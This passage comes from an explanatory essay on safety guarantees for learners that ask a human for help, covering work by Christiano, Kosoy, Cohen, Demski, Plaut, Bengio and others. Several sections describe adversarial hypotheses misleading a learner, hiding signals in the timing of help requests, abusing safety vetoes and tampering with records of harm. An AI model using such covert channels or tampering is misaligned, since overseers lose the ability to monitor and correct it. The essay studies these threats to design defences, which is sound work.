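While the true model stays among those kept, the imitator's probabilities also converge to the demonstrator's. The last theorem concerns dangerous events. It assumes fairness, meaning that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Let *p* be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let *s* be the right-hand side of the first theorem, and let *x* = *t*²*s* / (27*p*). The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true model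 stays among those kept, is at most:

*t*²*s* / [log *x* − 3 log log(1 + *x*^(1/3))]³

This limit approaches zero as *p* does, so something the demonstrator would almost never cause is also unlikely under the imitator. But the limit falls extremely slowly. In the easiest case, with two actions, two equally weighted models and α at 0.005, the theorem can guarantee that the imitator's risk stays below 1 per cent over 100 steps only if the demonstrator's risk is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰ (calculated with natural logarithms).

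The rule that no action more than doubles in probability gives a stronger guarantee here. Over 100 steps, the learner's risk is at most 2¹⁰⁰ times the demonstrator's, so a demonstrator risk below about 8 × 10⁻³³ is enough. With these figures, the theorem gives the stronger guarantee only for runs of about 300 billion steps or more. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that small errors need not compound exponentially forever.

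### How far adversarial hypotheses may outweigh the honest one

Paul Christiano accepted that a count like (1 − *w*)/*w* limits how often a Bayesian learner must ask about a person whose answers contain no randomness, but he doubted that the number would be small enough. If adversarial hypotheses have a combined weight of ε and the honest one has a weight of δ, each request they cause eliminates at least δ of their weight, so they can cause at most ε/δ requests. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

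At one request per second, 2¹⁰⁰ requests would take about 4 × 10²² years. Christiano expected that the number of requests might grow with the square of the ratio if the person behaves randomly, because adversarial hypotheses could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making outright errors. The square of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁶⁰.

The consensus rule therefore needs a prior that keeps the ratio small, the first of the two tiers described earlier. Vanessa Kosoy proposed one in her exchange with Christiano. It draws the laws of physics from a prior that favours short programs, and the bridge rule from random machines that take little compute to run but may have long descriptions. This allows long bridge rules equally for honest and simulated worlds, so simulators gain little by having a shorter one.

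Christiano had tried something similar but found a loophole: a giant universe could run every possible program, and the bridge rule could then select the useful one without lowering the hypothesis's prior probability. Kosoy answered that a random machine is very unlikely to contain the right selection rule, so this would lower the prior probability more than putting the program into the physics. Christiano still feared that an attacker could exploit any imperfection in the prior. Kosoy thought that most imperfections would affect honest and adversarial hypotheses alike, but neither had a proof.

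### When no hypothesis is exactly right

In an exchange with Michael Cohen, the imitation paper's first author, Demski objected that real hypotheses never have all the answers. He imagined a learner imitating a woman called Sally, who has unpredictable opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. A benign hypothesis happens to be right about flowers, and an adversarial one happens to be right about butter. If butter then becomes a big part of Sally's life, the benign hypothesis loses weight and may drop out of the leading 100 hypotheses. If those 100 are all adversarial, they can agree on a false prediction, and the learner will not ask.

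Cohen replied that there should also be a benign hypothesis that is right about butter. The relative weight of benign and adversarial hypotheses would then still be what matters, even if none is exactly true. He conceded that a learner might miss the benign version if it does not search through every reasonable hypothesis. He also expected an intelligent learner to combine a hypothesis about flowers with one about butter.

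Demski said this way of thinking was new to him and he was unsure what to make of it. Without a true hypothesis, the rankings can keep changing forever, and he saw no reason a benign hypothesis should always stay among any fixed number of top hypotheses. Cohen answered that over a finite lifetime, some benign hypothesis ends up best. Its weight can't have been vanishingly small earlier, or it would not have recovered, so a small enough α would have kept it.

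The answer shows that a suitable α exists, but designers must choose α before they know how the rankings will change. Logical induction has an advantage here, because its guarantees hold even if no trader is right about everything.

The two also disagreed about whether realizability is easier to achieve for imitation. Cohen said it is easier in theory, because a model of the demonstrator need not include the computer that runs the learner, but he did not think anyone could in practice compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. Demski objected that the computer does affect the demonstrator, since it decides when to call on them. The fairness assumption excludes such effects from the theorem about dangerous events.

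### The cost of running many hypotheses

Demski also complained that a learner comparing 100 hypotheses would be 100 times slower than one using a single hypothesis. Cohen answered that an ideal learner has to evaluate many hypotheses to find the best one anyway, so remembering the runners-up takes little extra work.

Demski replied that deep learning does not make that comparison. Training adjusts a single neural network, and earlier versions of it are too similar to the final one to serve as independent hypotheses. Developers would have to train 100 networks separately, and these might all have the same flaw because the same method trained them all. Christiano had a similar concern, and thought that each prediction might take more computation as the ratio of adversarial to honest weight grows.

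Cohen agreed that nobody knows how to extract sufficiently different models from a neural network. He thought this problem was clearer and perhaps easier than the original, and that practical solutions would most likely resemble a theoretical one. Demski said that people he knew had thought hard about the approach for a long time and concluded that it was fruitless.

### Requests as a way to send signals

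Demski's main worry was that adversarial hypotheses control when the learner asks for help. For instance, they might make a self-driving car ask just as it needs to avoid a crash. Cohen replied that an imitator copies what the person would do if asked for help at that moment. If the person would crash, accurate models predict the crash and the car crashes without asking, so an adversarial hypothesis adds no new danger. The remedy is to warn the person a few seconds before a request may come, so that the imitator learns from an alert driver.

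The timing of a request could also carry a message. Cohen pointed out that an adversarial hypothesis can choose only one moment to make its false prediction, because it then loses its weight. Choosing one step out of a million conveys about 20 bits. He asked Demski how a string of 20 ones and zeros could lead anyone to do something catastrophic. Designers could also add random requests to disguise the signal.

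This seems persuasive for one hypothesis but less so for many. If 99 adversarial hypotheses each pick a different step out of a million, the pattern of steps can convey about 1,450 bits, enough for a short paragraph. Cohen noted that any hypothesis not colluding with them could disrupt the message by making its own request. But if the ratio of weights is anywhere near 2¹⁰⁰, the message has no useful length limit. Demski held that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could exploit any such channel. Cohen thought this was a sensible rule for choosing research projects but probably false for a 20-bit channel.

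Christiano raised a different problem with asking. If many AI systems use the same rule, they might all stop and wait for people at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise the rest.

### Abstaining when an adversary chooses the questions

Later work looks for sets of hypotheses, or conditions on the world, that keep the number of requests small. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, point out that an adversary who chooses every question can force a KWIK learner to make as many requests as there are possible questions. In their model, natural questions come independently from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. One hypothesis in the set gives the true answer to every question. Errors always count against the learner, but abstentions count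 only on natural questions.

The consensus rule works well here for some sets of hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis answers "yes" to every number above some threshold between 0 and 1. After *n* natural questions, the next one falls between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes" with probability at most about 2/*n*. The learner makes no errors, and it abstains on about 28 of the first million natural questions.

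This kind of learner works badly if its hypotheses may also answer "yes" in a second, tiny range that could be anywhere. Some hypothesis then disagrees with the others on almost every question, so the learner hardly ever answers. A prior over all programs has the same problem, because for each question it contains a program that makes an exception for that question.

Goel and colleagues solve this by allowing some errors. Their learner measures how varied the remaining hypotheses are, then calculates how much of that variety would remain if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no". If at least 60 per cent would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the answer that would leave more. An error then removes at least 40 per cent of the variety, so errors cannot happen often.

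The result depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of questions to which the hypotheses can give every combination of answers. Over *T* rounds, the learner makes at most *d*² log *T* errors on average and abstains on at most 6*d* natural questions. If *d* is 10 and *T* is a million, these limits are about 1,400 errors and 60 abstentions.

The learner must know the distribution of natural questions. If it doesn't, Goel and colleagues have results only for special cases, such as sets of hypotheses with a VC dimension of 1, where the total number of errors and abstentions grows like the square root of *T* log *T*. In either case, an adversary can make the errors fall on high-stakes questions, so these guarantees suit a learner whose individual errors do limited harm.

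### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat every error as a possible catastrophe. Each action has some probability of avoiding irreparable harm, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all steps. A learner that is 99.9 per cent safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner never observes the probabilities, but it can ask a mentor what to do. The main theorems assume local generalization, meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

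Their first theorem shows that if the learner asks the mentor on a shrinking fraction of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section does not help with another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests. At least nine tenths of the sections never get a request, so the learner has to guess there, and it is wrong about half the time. If one wrong guess in 40,000 causes a catastrophe on average, the learner has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps.

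The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the situations are random enough.

The algorithm usually follows a policy that has agreed with the mentor so far. It asks the mentor when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action that the policy recommends. If a policy turns treacherous, the algorithm therefore either asks the mentor or takes an action that the mentor took in a similar situation, which can do little harm. This protection comes from local generalization and does not require a limit on how far adversarial policies outweigh the honest one.

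If *n* numbers describe each situation, the extra risk of catastrophe over all *T* steps shrinks roughly like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of requests grows like *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the values for a million steps:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Extra risk of catastrophe | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

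Both the extra risk and the proportion of requests eventually approach zero, but with ten numbers this takes far more than a million steps. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner only with its mentor, so the result is of little use if the mentor is unsafe.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the learner decline to act. A learner that always acts on the first round can suffer infinite expected loss. If every situation is far from any familiar one, the learner has no safe way to find out where acting is beneficial. When situations come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can learn, although its losses may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

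### Cautious bounds on harm

A learner can also use its hypotheses to veto dangerous actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of hypotheses in which one is correct, but the learner doesn't know which. A majority vote among the hypotheses may go against the correct one. But if an action is safe enough even under the most pessimistic hypothesis, it must also be safe enough under the correct one.

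Since the members are not equally credible, they use the same test as the imitator to decide which hypotheses to keep. If the true hypothesis has a starting weight of *w* and α is less than δ*w*, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every step:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept hypothesis

The designers choose δ, the risk that the guarantee fails. If *w* is 1 per cent and they accept a 5 per cent risk, α must be below 0.0005. The guarantee covers the first high-stakes decision as well as later ones, and it does not require independent data.

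In one experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between ten options whose rewards depended on an unknown pattern. If a reward was too high, the agent "died". A small α kept the agent alive but made it reject almost every option, so it earned little. With an α close to 1, it often died. With values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging the hypotheses. These hypotheses had no aims, so averaging was at less of a disadvantage than it would be in benign induction.

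An adversarial hypothesis can abuse the veto to block any action by predicting that the action will cause harm. The learner then rejects the action, so it may never observe anything that refutes the prediction. Under the imitator's rule, by contrast, a dissenting hypothesis risks losing weight whenever the demonstrator acts. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest, as a possible remedy, a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

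They also consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether they predict harm or records of harm. The two make identical predictions until someone tampers with the records, after which the data wrongly favour the hypothesis that predicts records. The learner can keep both hypotheses instead of choosing beforehand. If the hypothesis that predicts harm counts tampering as harmful, the learner can then reject the first action that would cause tampering.

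### Making novelty look dangerous

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that asks when it becomes pessimistic, without explicitly checking whether its hypotheses disagree. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After receiving good rewards for a long time, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over when the best future reward the agent can expect, averaged over time, falls to −1 or below.

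If *L* is 100 and the agent would otherwise expect a reward of 1, a roughly 2 per cent chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger this. The universal prior always contains short programs that predict normal rewards until some simple, unprecedented event and disaster afterwards. Such programs threaten an inductor that predicts with a mixture, but here they help make the agent cautious.

The safety result is that if a short program can recognise a kind of event, the agent's own planning never triggers that kind of event before a mentor has. The result does not cover harm that takes a long description to recognise, or harm that a mentor has already caused.

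The mentor also takes over at random times so the agent can learn from it. For all but about *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, the agent does almost as well as its best mentor. This requires the prior to include the true environment, but the limit on these exceptions depends only on the logarithm of that environment's weight. A weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ contributes a factor of about 69, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the limit on the imitator's requests.

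Learning is still slow. If the agent values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before, then under the theorem's schedule the mentor would still be acting about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step. That share would not fall to about 4 per cent until around step 10¹².

### Whether a market could ask for help

The consensus rule addresses the two gaps in logical induction that matter most for a single decision. An adversary that has earned a lot of influence cannot override a credible honest hypothesis on the first high-stakes question. Users can also see on each question whether to rely on the learner, so they don't need to know when it has become reliable in general.

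These guarantees require someone to be available to answer and a learner that runs many hypotheses, and the number of requests may be impractically large. Most of them also require one of the hypotheses to be exactly right, which logical induction does not. Asking does not help if nobody will know the answer in time, and it does not solve the problem of predictions that influence events, which the fairness assumption sets aside.

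None of these results combines the consensus rule with logical induction, and no published theorem seems to. Demski thought that logical induction and infra-Bayesianism handle the lack of a true hypothesis better, but he distrusted consensus rules in those theories too, for other reasons.

One obstacle is that traders do not have to make predictions, so it is unclear what agreement between them would mean. A market could instead request the answer whenever traders on both sides of a question stake at least a certain amount. In the earlier example, the honest trader could risk 2/1,024 of a dollar and the adversary 36/2,048. If the threshold were 2/1,024 of a dollar, the adversary would fail to mislead anyone on the high-stakes question. It could cause about nine requests before running out of money, provided that each answer arrived immediately and it won nothing in the meantime. The number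 of requests would again depend on how far the adversary's influence exceeded the honest trader's.
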